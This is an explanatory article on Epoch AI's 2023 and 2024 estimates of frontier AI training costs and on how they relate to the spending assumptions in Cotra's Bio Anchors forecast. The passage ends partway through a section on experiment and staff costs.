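# Epoch AI's estimates of AI training costs, 2023 and 2024

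## What a training cost measures, and what Bio Anchors assumed about spending

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on machine learning systems and their hardware, has published two estimates of what it costs to train such systems. The first, Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (31 January 2023), covers 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Cottier, Rahman and four colleagues from Epoch AI and Stanford University rebuilt the estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), using hardware purchases, electricity, cloud rental prices and staff pay.

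*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually known as Bio Anchors, forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI (TAI). To make that forecast, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, had to guess how spending on training would grow. The report predates both Epoch studies and uses the same few terms.

A neural network learns from its training data through small corrections to its parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total used to train a system is its training compute. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The similar-looking unit FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, not an amount of arithmetic.

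Most of the figures in both studies cover only the final training run, the one that produces the finished model. Developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts, data collection, fine-tuning for particular uses, and researchers. Cottier left out all of these costs in 2023. The 2024 paper includes the costs of experiments and research staff for four models.

### One run, three costs

If a developer buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, including each chip's share of the servers and network cables, the acquisition cost is $300 million. The developer has spent this money before training anything.

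The developer then trains one model on the whole cluster for 73 days, a fifth of a year, and afterwards keeps the chips for other work. If the developer replaces the chips after two years, the run has used up a tenth of their working life, so its amortized cost is a tenth of their price, or $30 million. Electricity adds only about $1.8 million, at one kilowatt per chip and ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

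Another developer owns no chips and rents 10,000 of them from a cloud company for the same 73 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the 17.5 million chip-hours cost about $53 million. That price has to cover the cloud company's electricity, buildings and idle hours, and leave a profit. The margin can be wide. Epoch AI noted that in August 2022 Google Cloud took 55% off the hourly price of its own AI chips, called TPUs, for customers who committed to three years. Google presumably still made money at the lower price.

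The same training run therefore costs $300 million, $32 million or $53 million, depending on how cost is measured, and none of these figures is wrong. Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortized cost for studying the economics of training and deploying models over a long period, and the acquisition cost for judging how much capital a newcomer must raise and put at risk. Anyone can look up rental prices, but they tend to overstate the cost for a company that owns its hardware.

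The amortized figure also depends on the rule for spreading the purchase price. Cottier and colleagues charge each run for the value the hardware loses during training as better chips come onto the market, instead of assuming a fixed two-year life. They put the loss at about 28% a year. Under that rule, the invented run, on brand-new chips, would cost about $19 million before electricity instead of $30 million.

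Outsiders rarely know how many chips a developer used or for how long, but they can more often estimate the training compute. Converting compute into dollars requires two more quantities. One is price-performance, the speed a chip offers per dollar of its price. If each chip in the invented example has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it offers about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar.

Utilization is the share of that top speed achieved during training. It falls well short of 100%, partly because chips that split a model between them spend time waiting for data from one another. The examples Epoch AI collected include 20% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, both language models.

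The conversion is then:

FLOP per dollar = price-performance × utilization × working life in seconds

cost = training compute ÷ FLOP per dollar

At 35% utilization, the hypothetical cluster performs 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its 73 days. Over a two-year life, each dollar of hardware provides about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Dividing the first number by the second gives $30 million, the same amortized cost as before. The result depends on the inputs. If utilization were half as high, for example, the same compute would cost $60 million.

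### Growth rates and intervals

Training costs grow by multiples, so the studies often give growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. One OOM is a factor of ten. A rate of *g* OOM per year multiplies the cost by 10 to the power *g* each year. Since a doubling is 0.301 OOM, the doubling time in years is 0.301 divided by *g*.

| OOM per year | Yearly multiple | Doubling time | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
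| 0.12 | 1.3× | 2.5 years | Price-performance of graphics chips (GPUs), 2006–2021 |
| 0.15 | 1.4× | 2 years | Spending after 2025, as Cotra assumed it |
| 0.20 | 1.6× | 18 months | Cost of systems with unusually high compute, Epoch AI (2023) |
| 0.38 | 2.4× | 9.5 months | Cost of the most compute-intensive models, Cottier and colleagues |
| 0.49 | 3.1× | 7 months | Cost of all systems, Epoch AI (2023) |
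| 0.60 | 4× | 6 months | Spending from 2020 to 2025, as Cotra assumed it |

Growth rates measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) can be added and subtracted. If training compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year and FLOP per dollar by 0.1, cost grows by 0.4 OOM a year.

To find a growth rate, Cottier plotted the logarithm of each system's cost against its publication date and fitted a straight line, called a log-linear trend. Equal vertical distances on this plot represent equal multiples, so a straight line means that costs rise by the same percentage every year. The slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. For example, if the line passes through $1 million in 2016 and $100 million in 2020, costs have risen by two OOM in four years, or 0.5 OOM per year.

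The slope depends on which systems are in the dataset. Epoch AI measured this dependence with a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random samples from the data (with repeats allowed) and fitting a line to each. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes form the 90% interval, which runs from 0.37 to 0.56 OOM per year for all systems. After ten years, costs growing at the two ends of that range would differ by a factor of about 80 if they started equal.

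This kind of interval measures uncertainty in the slope, not in the dollar amounts. If every estimate were three times too low, the line would sit lower but have the same slope, which is why Cottier trusted the growth rates more than the cost of any single system. Some of the other 90% intervals in the 2023 report are Cottier's own judgement of where the true value probably lies, rather than the result of a regression.

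### Why forecasters wanted a dollar figure

Chips get cheaper every year, so a FLOP count is a poor measure of how much a developer spent to train a system. The dollar cost shows what the developer was willing to pay. Cottier wanted to use it to forecast how fast AI will progress, insofar as progress depends on money, and which organizations will be able to afford transformative AI when it becomes possible.

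Bio Anchors uses the dollar figure directly. It defines a transformative model as one whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 methods, using a very wide probability distribution based on several comparisons with biology. These range from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, with a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP, to all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved, around 10⁴¹ FLOP.

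The other half of the forecast concerns what anyone could afford. As Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the framework explains, Cotra projected how cheap compute would become and how much a developer would pay for one run. Multiplying the two gives the largest affordable run in each year:

largest affordable run (FLOP) = FLOP per dollar × willingness to spend (dollars)

For 2025, Cotra assumed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and spending of $1 billion, enough for a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, in her model, FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years and spending doubles every two years. By 2035, FLOP per dollar has grown 16-fold and spending 32-fold, so the largest affordable run is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a transformative model needs. The probability that someone can afford to train such a model in a given year is the share of the distribution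 of compute requirements that lies below the largest affordable run.

The result depends heavily on the spending input. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post Hadshar co-wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaces Cotra's inputs with the median inputs of superforecasters (people with a strong record in prediction) from a tournament the institute ran in 2022. This lowers the probability that the necessary compute is affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. Slower growth in spending caused more of the drop than any other replaced input.

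### Cotra's path for spending

Cotra's "willingness to spend" is the most any developer would pay for the compute of a single training run. It excludes salaries, data and smaller experiments. It includes runs kept secret, and it dates each run by its completion, which may come well before publication.

The spending path starts with $1 billion for the most expensive run in 2025. Reaching that from 2020 required spending to double about every six months, which Hadshar quotes Cotra as saying matched both the recent pace and the resources of companies such as Google. Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased model of the time had already cost $2 million to $8 million, and thought a run costing at least $80 million was quite likely by the end of 2021. In this account, several companies were excited enough about deep learning to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced little more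 than promising research results.

After that, Cotra expected growth to slow. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she wrote that beyond about $1 billion, "raising money and justifying further spending would become noticeably more difficult", even for very well-resourced labs.

For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from 2040, supposing that a company would by then have a real prospect of training a transformative model. Hadshar sets out the steps with page references. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Such companies were worth roughly ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion, and Cotra thought one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its value for such a project. That would raise another $100 billion to $500 billion, and the companies would probably grow before 2040. A whole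 project could therefore cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which Cotra judged would be two to ten times the compute cost of its final training run. She settled on $100 billion for that run in 2040.

Cotra also capped the path at 1% of the richest country's GDP, based on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy, which Cotra assumed would grow 3% a year.

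The doubling time needs some care, because different versions of it are in circulation. Cotra's text derives it from the two endpoints, $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, and gives "about two years". The exact figure is nearer 2.3. Public copies of the accompanying spreadsheet differ, with two years in one and 2.5 in another. Cottier noticed the 2.5, suspected a later update, and went by the text, while Hadshar used 2.5. The choice makes a visible difference by the 2030s:

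| Start of year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $4 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $16 billion |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $64 billion |

The two-year doubling time is the better one to compare with Epoch AI's estimates, because it appears in the 2020 text and Cottier compared it with the data. If spending doubles every two years, it passes $233 billion, which was 1% of American GDP in 2021, in late 2040. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, it does so in late 2044.

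Both dates are based on a ceiling fixed at its 2021 level. If the ceiling rises by 3% a year, spending on the two-year path doesn't reach it until 2042 or 2043, at roughly $440 billion. In Cotra's own curve, spending growth slows gradually towards the growth rate of the economy, rather than abruptly at the ceiling. Epoch AI interprets the curve as limited by GDP growth from around 2035.

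## The 2023 report: cost inferred from compute and chip prices

Cottier estimated the costs in Epoch AI's 2023 report from training compute because few developers published how many chips they had used or for how long. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) gave compute estimates for more than 120 "milestone" systems, which had over 1,000 citations, clearly improved on earlier results, or were historically important in some other way. Cottier took all 124 systems with a compute estimate and a publication date after 2006 from an updated version of the paper's database.

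Cottier divided each system's compute by FLOP per dollar, assuming that every chip lasts two years before replacement and that every training run achieves 35% of the chip's top speed. Cotra had used the same two values. The 35% is the midpoint between two rules of thumb, 30% for large language models and 40% for other systems. The costs are in 2020 dollars and exclude electricity, networking equipment and staff.

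Errors in these two inputs don't affect the growth rate as long as the true values didn't drift between 2009 and 2022. But if developers got steadily better at keeping their chips busy, for example, costs grew more slowly than Cottier estimated.

### GPT-3 as a worked example

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, a data-center chip made by NVIDIA. Cottier priced a V100 at about $9,030 and took its top speed as 112 trillion FLOP per second. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview for the cloud company Lambda, put the training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The calculation has three steps:

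price-performance = 1.12 × 10¹⁴ ÷ $9,030 ≈ 1.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar

FLOP per dollar = 1.24 × 10¹⁰ × 0.35 × 6.31 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.74 × 10¹⁷

cost = 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (2.74 × 10¹⁷) ≈ $1.15 million

Cottier estimates that training GPT-3 cost $1.1 million. This assumes the chips ran at 35% of their top speed, but according to a 2021 paper that Cottier cites, they averaged 22%, or about 25 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed the cost is $1.8 million. Electricity would add about $167,000 (1,287 megawatt-hours at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour). From this one example, Cottier judged energy small enough to ignore.

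The compute figures have a less visible problem. When Epoch AI's researchers could not directly count the operations used to train a system, they estimated the number from chip type and training time, often assuming 10% utilization. Wherever Cottier converted a figure based on 10% into dollars assuming 35% utilization, the cost came out too low by a factor of 3.5.

### Two ways to price the chips

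Cottier ran the calculation with two sources of chip prices. For Method 1, Cottier estimated price-performance on each system's publication date from an existing trend line through 470 graphics chips (GPUs). This works for all 124 systems, but the trend line describes an average chip, while developers buy particular chips months or years before publication, and price-performance improves in jumps as new chips come out.

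For Method 2, Cottier used the price and top speed of the chip the developer actually used, as in the GPT-3 example. Cottier searched the publications for chip names, which took about two minutes each, and found the hardware for 78 systems. Of these, 48 used NVIDIA chips and at least 25 used Google's TPUs, for which Cottier had no price data. The Method 2 sample therefore includes only the 48 NVIDIA systems and lacks several of the largest systems, including PaLM and DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo.

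Method 2 gives costs about twice as high as Method 1 on average. For GPT-3, for instance, the estimate is $700,000 under Method 1 and $1.1 million under Method 2. Method 1 uses a trend line that includes gaming cards, and NVIDIA's data-center chips offered about 2.5 times less speed per dollar than that line. Cottier suspected that NVIDIA set high prices to leave room for negotiation with big customers. Data-center chips also transfer data between chips faster, which matters for training but is not measured by FLOP per second.

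Cottier trusted Method 1 more for the growth rate, because it had the larger sample, and Method 2 more for the cost of a single system.

| Systems | Chip prices | Number of systems | Growth, OOM per year (90% interval) | Cost on the trend line, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2009–2022 | General GPU trend (Method 1) | 124 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | $0.02 to $80,000 |
| All, 2009–2022 | Actual NVIDIA chip (Method 2) | 48 | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) | $0.10 to $80,000 |
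| All, 2009–2022 | Weighted mix of both | n/a | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.56) | n/a |
| Large-scale, 2015–2022 | General GPU trend (Method 1) | 25 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | $30,000 to $1 million |

The gap between 0.51 and 0.44 comes from differences in the samples rather than the prices. When Cottier applied the general GPU trend to the same 48 systems, the slope was again 0.44. The headline rate of 0.49 adds little to the compute trend. Compute for milestone systems grew by about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.12, and the difference, 0.53, is close to the headline rate.

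The Method 1 rate is fairly stable across periods, ranging from 0.44 to 0.58. The Method 2 rate varies more, falling from 0.84 before September 2015 (based on nine systems) to 0.35 afterwards.

### Slower growth among the largest systems

The large-scale group consists of systems that used far more compute than was usual at the time. In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that such systems used 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the main trend, and that their compute doubled about every 10 months instead of every six. The researchers acknowledged that the cut-off was debatable and that it was hard to be certain of a separate trend, although moving the cut-off made little difference to the result. Cottier started from their list and added five recent models after looking at the plot.

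Their estimated cost grew by only 0.2 OOM a year, or 1.6-fold, against 3.1-fold for all systems. Much of the difference comes from a few early outliers, whose high costs make the fitted trend less steep. By Cottier's estimate, AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million in October 2017, about 5,000 times the trend for all systems at that date. The next system to cost more was the language model Megatron-Turing NLG, at $2.1 million, four years later. PaLM, at $3.2 million in 2022, was only about 50 times the trend.

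The choice of systems may have flattened the cost trend further. Cottier and colleagues later found that selecting models by their distance from the compute trend leaves out many earlier ones and makes costs appear to grow more slowly.

The two trends can't both continue for long, because the line for all systems would overtake the line for large-scale ones. The large-scale line was about 12 times higher in mid-2022, but at these rates the lines cross in about four years. By 2030 an average milestone system would cost $500 million and a large-scale one only $80 million.

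Cottier saw this but still concluded that the cost of the most expensive runs was growing "significantly slower" than that of the rest. Cottier thought the outliers made the future cost of large systems more uncertain but did not undermine the finding, which also matched the slowdown other forecasters expected. That match is weak support, because those forecasters were reasoning about what companies could afford in later years, not measuring past costs.

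Cottier checked the outliers' influence on the trend for all systems. Starting the trend in September 2015 gives growth of 0.44 OOM a year, while starting it just after AlphaGo Zero, in late October 2017, gives 0.58. Cottier published no such comparison for the 25 large-scale systems, where a few outliers would matter more.

Epoch AI's later analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, supports some kind of slowdown. After about 2018, growth in frontier compute fell to 4.2-fold a year if AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master are excluded. But that is 0.62 orders of magnitude a year, well above the roughly 0.4 of the original large-scale compute trend. Epoch AI also warned that the rate depends on how outliers are treated.

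### Cloud-based estimates of the same runs

Other people had estimated the cost of some of these runs from cloud rental prices, and their figures were 3 to 23 times higher.

| System | Cottier's estimate | Cloud-based estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $1.1 million (Method 2) | $4.6 million |
| PaLM | $3.2 million (Method 1) | $9.2 million, $17 million and $23.1 million |
| AlphaGo Zero | $1.5 million (Method 1) | $35 million |

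The gap between Li's and Cottier's GPT-3 estimates comes from chip speed and hourly price. Li assumed a speed of 28 trillion FLOP per second, at which a single V100 would need 355 years to train the model, and a rental price of $1.50 an hour. Cottier's assumptions amount to 39 trillion FLOP per second and 52 cents an hour. The difference in price accounts for a factor of 2.9 and the difference in speed for a factor of 1.4, which together explain the whole gap.

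The three PaLM figures come from Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing hardware. He got $17 million by multiplying Google's reported chip time by the rental price. He got $23.1 million by starting from training compute, as Cottier did, but using rental prices. The $9.2 million figure estimates what training would have cost if Google had rented NVIDIA chips from a cheaper cloud company.

The AlphaGo Zero figure needed more guesswork, because DeepMind did not publish the number of machines that played the practice games. A blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), inferred the machine time from the number of games, an average of 211 moves per game and the thinking time per move. The longer of DeepMind's two runs lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. At four TPUs per machine and $6.50 per TPU-hour, that run would cost an outsider $35.4 million to repeat. The post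 noted that the rental price probably included a sizeable profit margin.

Cottier attributed the gaps mainly to that margin. Google trained PaLM in its own data center, so it did not pay a cloud company's profit. Taking Google's 55% discount for three-year customers off the $23.1 million leaves $10.4 million, still three times Cottier's estimate. The argument is weaker for GPT-3 because Cottier treated Li's $1.50 as an undiscounted hourly price, whereas Li described it as the lowest three-year price available.

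### Cottier's correction

Cottier also listed and roughly quantified the likely errors in the Method 2 estimates. Large buyers probably pay about half the reported chip price, and companies were involved in 77% of the systems, so this discount lowers the average cost by 39%. Chips also get cheaper after their release, which lowers the cost by another 25%. With both reductions, the true cost would be 46% of the estimate.

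Other errors make the estimate too low. Perhaps a fifth of developers rented their chips, at about three times the cost of owning them, which adds 40% to the average. Electricity and networking add 20% each. Together, these three additions double the cost. The reductions and additions nearly cancel, which surprised Cottier.

That left the estimates far below the cloud-based ones, so Cottier raised them partway, based on the figures for PaLM. Method 1 costs are about half of Method 2 costs, so PaLM's $3.2 million under Method 1 corresponds to $6.4 million under Method 2. The discounted cloud figure of $10.4 million is 1.6 times that, and Cottier rounded the ratio up to 2.

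Cottier's best guess was therefore that a system's true cost is twice the Method 2 estimate, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 10 times. For GPT-3, that gives $2.2 million, with an interval from $440,000 to $11 million. The doubling depends on a single system, and the width of the interval comes from Cottier's own ranges for the inputs: a factor of two either way for chip price, compute and hardware life, and 10% to 60% for utilization.

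AlphaGo Zero fits poorly with even the corrected figures. Cottier cited a 2017 magazine article in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, put the cost of the program's hardware at up to $35 million. Cottier took this to be the purchase price of chips that DeepMind also used for other work, and guessed that the run cost at least half as much, about $17 million. PaLM's corrected cost is only about $13 million. If Cottier was right on both points, the most expensive run of 2017 cost more than PaLM did five years later. That would support slow growth in the cost of the most expensive runs, though only because of one extraordinary project.

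### The CSET projection

Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated much higher costs in *AI and Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They extrapolated from OpenAI's 2018 finding that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, and priced that compute at Google's rental rate for TPUs, assuming 100% utilization. On this trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million, and by June 2026 a single run would cost more than the US GDP. If FLOP per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

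Lohn and Musser wanted to show that the trend had to break within two or three years at the latest, and they did not expect anyone to spend such sums. Their own figures suggest that the trend had already broken, since the trend line was at more than five times GPT-3's compute when OpenAI released the model.

Cottier thought the $450 million starting point was far too high and was 70% confident that the most expensive training run of 2021 had cost less than $45 million. Lohn and Musser said by email that they had not meant the figure as an accurate estimate of the highest cost that year.

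The inputs in Lohn and Musser's CSET report imply that costs grow by about 1.0 order of magnitude a year, twice Cottier's rate for all systems. Those inputs include OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute, which was based on only about 15 systems. Epoch AI, with roughly ten times as much data, found a doubling time closer to six months. From 2022, a 100,000-fold rise in cost would take until 2027 at Lohn and Musser's rate, 2032 at Cottier's rate for all systems and 2043 at his rate for large-scale systems.

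### When a run would cost $233 billion

Cottier used the growth rates to estimate when the most expensive run would pass $233 billion, the ceiling Cotra had set at 1% of American GDP. The simple extrapolations start from the most expensive system in the data, Minerva, a mathematical language model that Google built by training PaLM further. Its estimated cost was $3.27 million.

| Starting cost | Growth, OOM per year | Year the cost passes $233 billion (90% interval) |
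|---|---|---|
| $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.49, the rate for all systems | 2032 (2031 to 2036) |
| $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.2, the large-scale rate | 2047 (2035 to 2071) |
| $200 million in 2025 | 0.3, Cottier's own judgement | 2036 (2032 to 2065) |
| $380 million in 2025 | 0.2, after deferring to others | 2040 (2033 to 2062) |

The last row is Cottier's best guess. Its starting cost (90% interval $55 million to $1.5 billion) is about six times the $60 million estimated for 2025 by simply extrapolating from Minerva. Most of the difference comes from Cottier's view that the Method 1 estimates are too low.

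The growth rate depends even more on judgement. Cottier first combined the rates for all systems and large-scale systems into 0.39 OOM a year. Starting from Minerva's cost, a training run would reach $200 billion by 2035 at that rate, which Cottier considered possible but less likely than not. Cotra's argument that spending would slow after 2025 and Lohn and Musser's argument that it could not approach GDP were further reasons for a lower rate. Cottier cut the rate by 25%, to 0.3 after rounding. For an alternative estimate that deferred more to Cotra's view, Cottier cut it by 50%, to 0.2. Cottier wrote that the size of this cut was "entirely based on my intuition".

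The lower growth rate delays the forecast by about eight years. At 0.39 OOM a year, the cost of a training run would grow from $380 million in 2025 to $233 billion by about 2032, instead of 2040. Cotra had expected spending to reach $100 billion by 2040, which is the same order of magnitude. But Cottier had borrowed the ceiling from Cotra and lowered the growth rate largely because of Cotra's reasoning, so the similarity between the two forecasts isn't independent support for Bio Anchors.

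Cottier also meant the 0.2 OOM a year as an average over the whole period until transformative AI. He expected the cost of large systems to grow faster than 0.3 OOM a year for two to five years at some point, once AI had a clear effect on the economy.

In February 2023, shortly after publication, Cottier removed extrapolations from the report's plots so that readers would not take them for reliable predictions. Cottier also rewrote the summary, which had offered only a best guess about future growth, to give the year spending would reach the threshold under different assumptions.

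## The 2024 revision: hardware, energy, rental prices and staff

In 2023 Cottier had no prices for Google's TPUs, ignored servers, networking and electricity, and assumed the same utilization for every system. Cottier and colleagues filled most of these gaps in 2024. They used developers' published chip types, chip counts, training times and utilization rates where available. They also collected 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

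Cottier and colleagues also chose the models differently. They started with 276 notable models from October 2015 to December 2023, kept those among the ten most compute-intensive at release, and called these frontier models. They left out fine-tuned versions of models already on the list, a rule that would exclude Minerva, the most expensive system in the 2023 data. The first version of their paper, from May 2024, had 45 frontier models and 95% intervals. The February 2025 revision has 41 models and 90% intervals, with the same main growth rate.

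### From chip price to training cost

The calculation starts with the price of one chip and adds the cost of the rest of the server, which includes ordinary processors, memory and links between chips. For three generations of NVIDIA hardware, a complete eight-chip server cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as eight loose chips. Cottier and colleagues used the average, 1.64, where they had no specific figure. Networking between servers makes up about 19% of a cluster's cost, which adds a further factor of 1.23 and brings the cost of an installed chip to about twice the price of the chip alone.

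The yearly 28% loss of value equals 0.14 OOM, the rate at which the price-performance of machine-learning GPUs improves. The loss compounds, so a two-year-old chip is worth 52% of its original cost. The amortized cost, which is the loss during the run itself, takes three steps to calculate:

installed cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

value at start = installed cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

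amortized cost = value at start × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

The 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. This straight-line approximation would overstate the loss over a whole year, at 32% instead of 28%, but the median run with a known length took only about 33 days. The approximation is also useful because outsiders can often estimate chip-hours from training compute without knowing the number of chips or days.

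For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million and the training run about $40 million. OpenAI trained the model on A100s, NVIDIA's successor to the V100, but did not publish how many. An unofficial account on the investing site Longport (2023) gives about 25,000. At the 2020 price of $15,000 per chip and the A100's server factor of 1.66, 25,000 chips would cost about $770 million installed, close to the paper's rounded $800 million.

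The A100 came out in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery. Training ended in August 2022. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives its length as 90 to 100 days, based on Epoch AI's model database. Training therefore began around May 2022, about 1.75 years after the hardware became available:

value at start = $800 million × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) ≈ $455 million

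amortized cost = $455 million × 0.32 × 95 ÷ 365 ≈ $38 million

Electricity adds a few million dollars, bringing the total to about $40 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate the electricity cost from the server's rated power, the share of that power GPUs typically draw (75%), an allowance for cooling and the industrial price of electricity. On average across all frontier models, energy makes up 9% of the amortized cost, chips 44%, the rest of the server 29% and networking between servers 17%.

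The assumed depreciation is questionable because it makes the cluster 43% cheaper by the time training starts, while new A100s in the paper's price list cost $12,500 in 2022, only 17% less than in 2020. Slower depreciation raises the estimated cost by making the hardware worth more when training starts, but also lowers it because the hardware loses a smaller share of its value during the run. A rate of 0.10 OOM a year lowers the estimates by 15% on average, and a rate of 0.18 raises them by 10%. Neither significantly changes the growth rate.

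### How much the new accounting changes

In 2023 Epoch AI spread a chip's price over two years, so a year of use cost half the chip price. In 2024 it instead charged 32% of the hardware's current value per year, with that value starting at the installed cost, about twice the chip price. A year of use then cost 65% of the chip price for new hardware, or 1.3 times the old charge, and 47% for year-old hardware, or 0.94 times the old charge. When GPT-4's training began, its A100s were old enough that the new charge was about three-quarters of the old one.

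The two changes therefore nearly cancel, so the new accounting alone barely changes the estimates. GPT-4 is a good test because it came out after the 2023 report. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With the A100's price and top speed, 35% utilization and a two-year hardware life, the old formula gives about $44 million, close to the new estimate.

### Growth of 2.4x a year

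Cottier and colleagues fitted log-linear trends to several kinds of cost:

| Cost measured | Number of models | Yearly growth (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4× (2.0 to 2.9) |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 3.0× (2.4 to 3.7) |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× (2.1 to 3.1) |
| Hardware acquisition | 40 | 2.5× (2.1 to 3.0) |

To estimate rental costs, Epoch AI matched each developer with its most likely cloud provider, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and multiplied the chip-hours by that provider's price. It used the price for a three-year commitment even for short runs, because quotes it requested showed that customers could negotiate prices well below the listed rates. The resulting estimates still averaged about twice the amortized costs.

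The similar growth rates suggest that the trend does not depend much on how Cottier and colleagues priced a chip-hour. They are weaker evidence about the chip-hour counts, because both methods use the same ones.

TPUs are the least certain part of the data. Google rents them out but has never sold them, so Cottier and colleagues made a low and a high guess at what each version cost Google. The low guess scales down the manufacturing cost of NVIDIA's H100 according to the TPU's speed and release date, leaving out Google's design costs and the disadvantage of smaller production runs. The high guess is the price of an NVIDIA chip with equivalent performance, which includes NVIDIA's profit. For the fourth version, the guesses are about $2,200 and $12,100. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about $5,200, and the mean for every other version is also roughly $5,000.

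These guesses matter most for Google's Gemini Ultra. AltIndex's *AI Model Training Cost Have Skyrocketed by more than 4,300% Since 2020* lists both kinds of estimate from Epoch AI and Stanford. GPT-4 cost an estimated $41 million amortized and $78 million at cloud prices, while Gemini Ultra cost $30 million amortized and $191 million at cloud prices. Gemini Ultra used more compute than GPT-4, so its lower amortized cost surprised Cottier and colleagues. They attributed it partly to Google avoiding NVIDIA's markup and partly to depreciation, since in their model the TPUs had lost about half their value before training began.

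Removing all TPU models raises cost growth to about 3x a year, a statistically significant difference. It also excludes AlphaGo Zero, the expensive early outlier that flattened the 2023 trend, so the difference doesn't show that the TPU prices are wrong.

Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, had also said that training costs were roughly tripling each year, in an interview for *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). Sevilla reasoned that compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3. But the chips developers bought may have improved faster. Between NVIDIA's P100 in 2016 and the A100 in 2020, speed per dollar at 16-bit precision rose about sixfold, or 1.6-fold a year. Dividing fourfold compute growth by 1.6 implies that costs grew 2.5-fold a year. Two chips are thin evidence, but they suggest how compute could quadruple each year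 while costs grew only about 2.4-fold.

### Why the slow trend for large systems disappeared

In the 2023 estimates, the cost of training large-scale systems appeared to grow only 1.6-fold a year. The 2024 sample also consists of unusually large models, but their costs grew 2.4-fold a year. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers decided which models were large.

Epoch AI later gave the cut-off for the old large-scale group as 0.76 standard deviations above the average, on a logarithmic scale, within a two-year window. Few early models met it, so the fitted line starts high. A top ten always includes ten models, so it also includes cheaper ones that were near the frontier in 2016, and its line starts lower.

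Cottier and colleagues selected frontier models in four ways to test whether the selection method affected their estimate of cost growth. Most methods gave similar results, but taking the 20% of models furthest above the compute trend produced visibly slower growth. Taking the top three, five or 20 models in the ranking gave roughly the same rate as taking the top ten.

Epoch AI's figures for training compute show that the definition was only part of the problem. In 2022 its researchers found that the compute of large-scale systems grew 2.3-fold a year. Using data up to May 2024, they found 3.7-fold annual growth with the same definition and 5.3-fold with the top-ten definition. On a logarithmic scale, the change of definition accounts for a little under half of the increase from 2.3-fold to 5.3-fold, and the rest comes from a larger database and a longer period (2010 to 2024 instead of 2016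 to 2022). No one has published the same breakdown for dollar costs, but the cost sample also gained later models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

The estimated cost of AlphaGo Zero also fell, from $1.5 million in the 2023 report to $600,000 in the first version of the 2024 paper, which lowers the early part of the trend.

### Experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development costs of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They first multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor to account for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They gave this factor a median of 2.2 and a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4.

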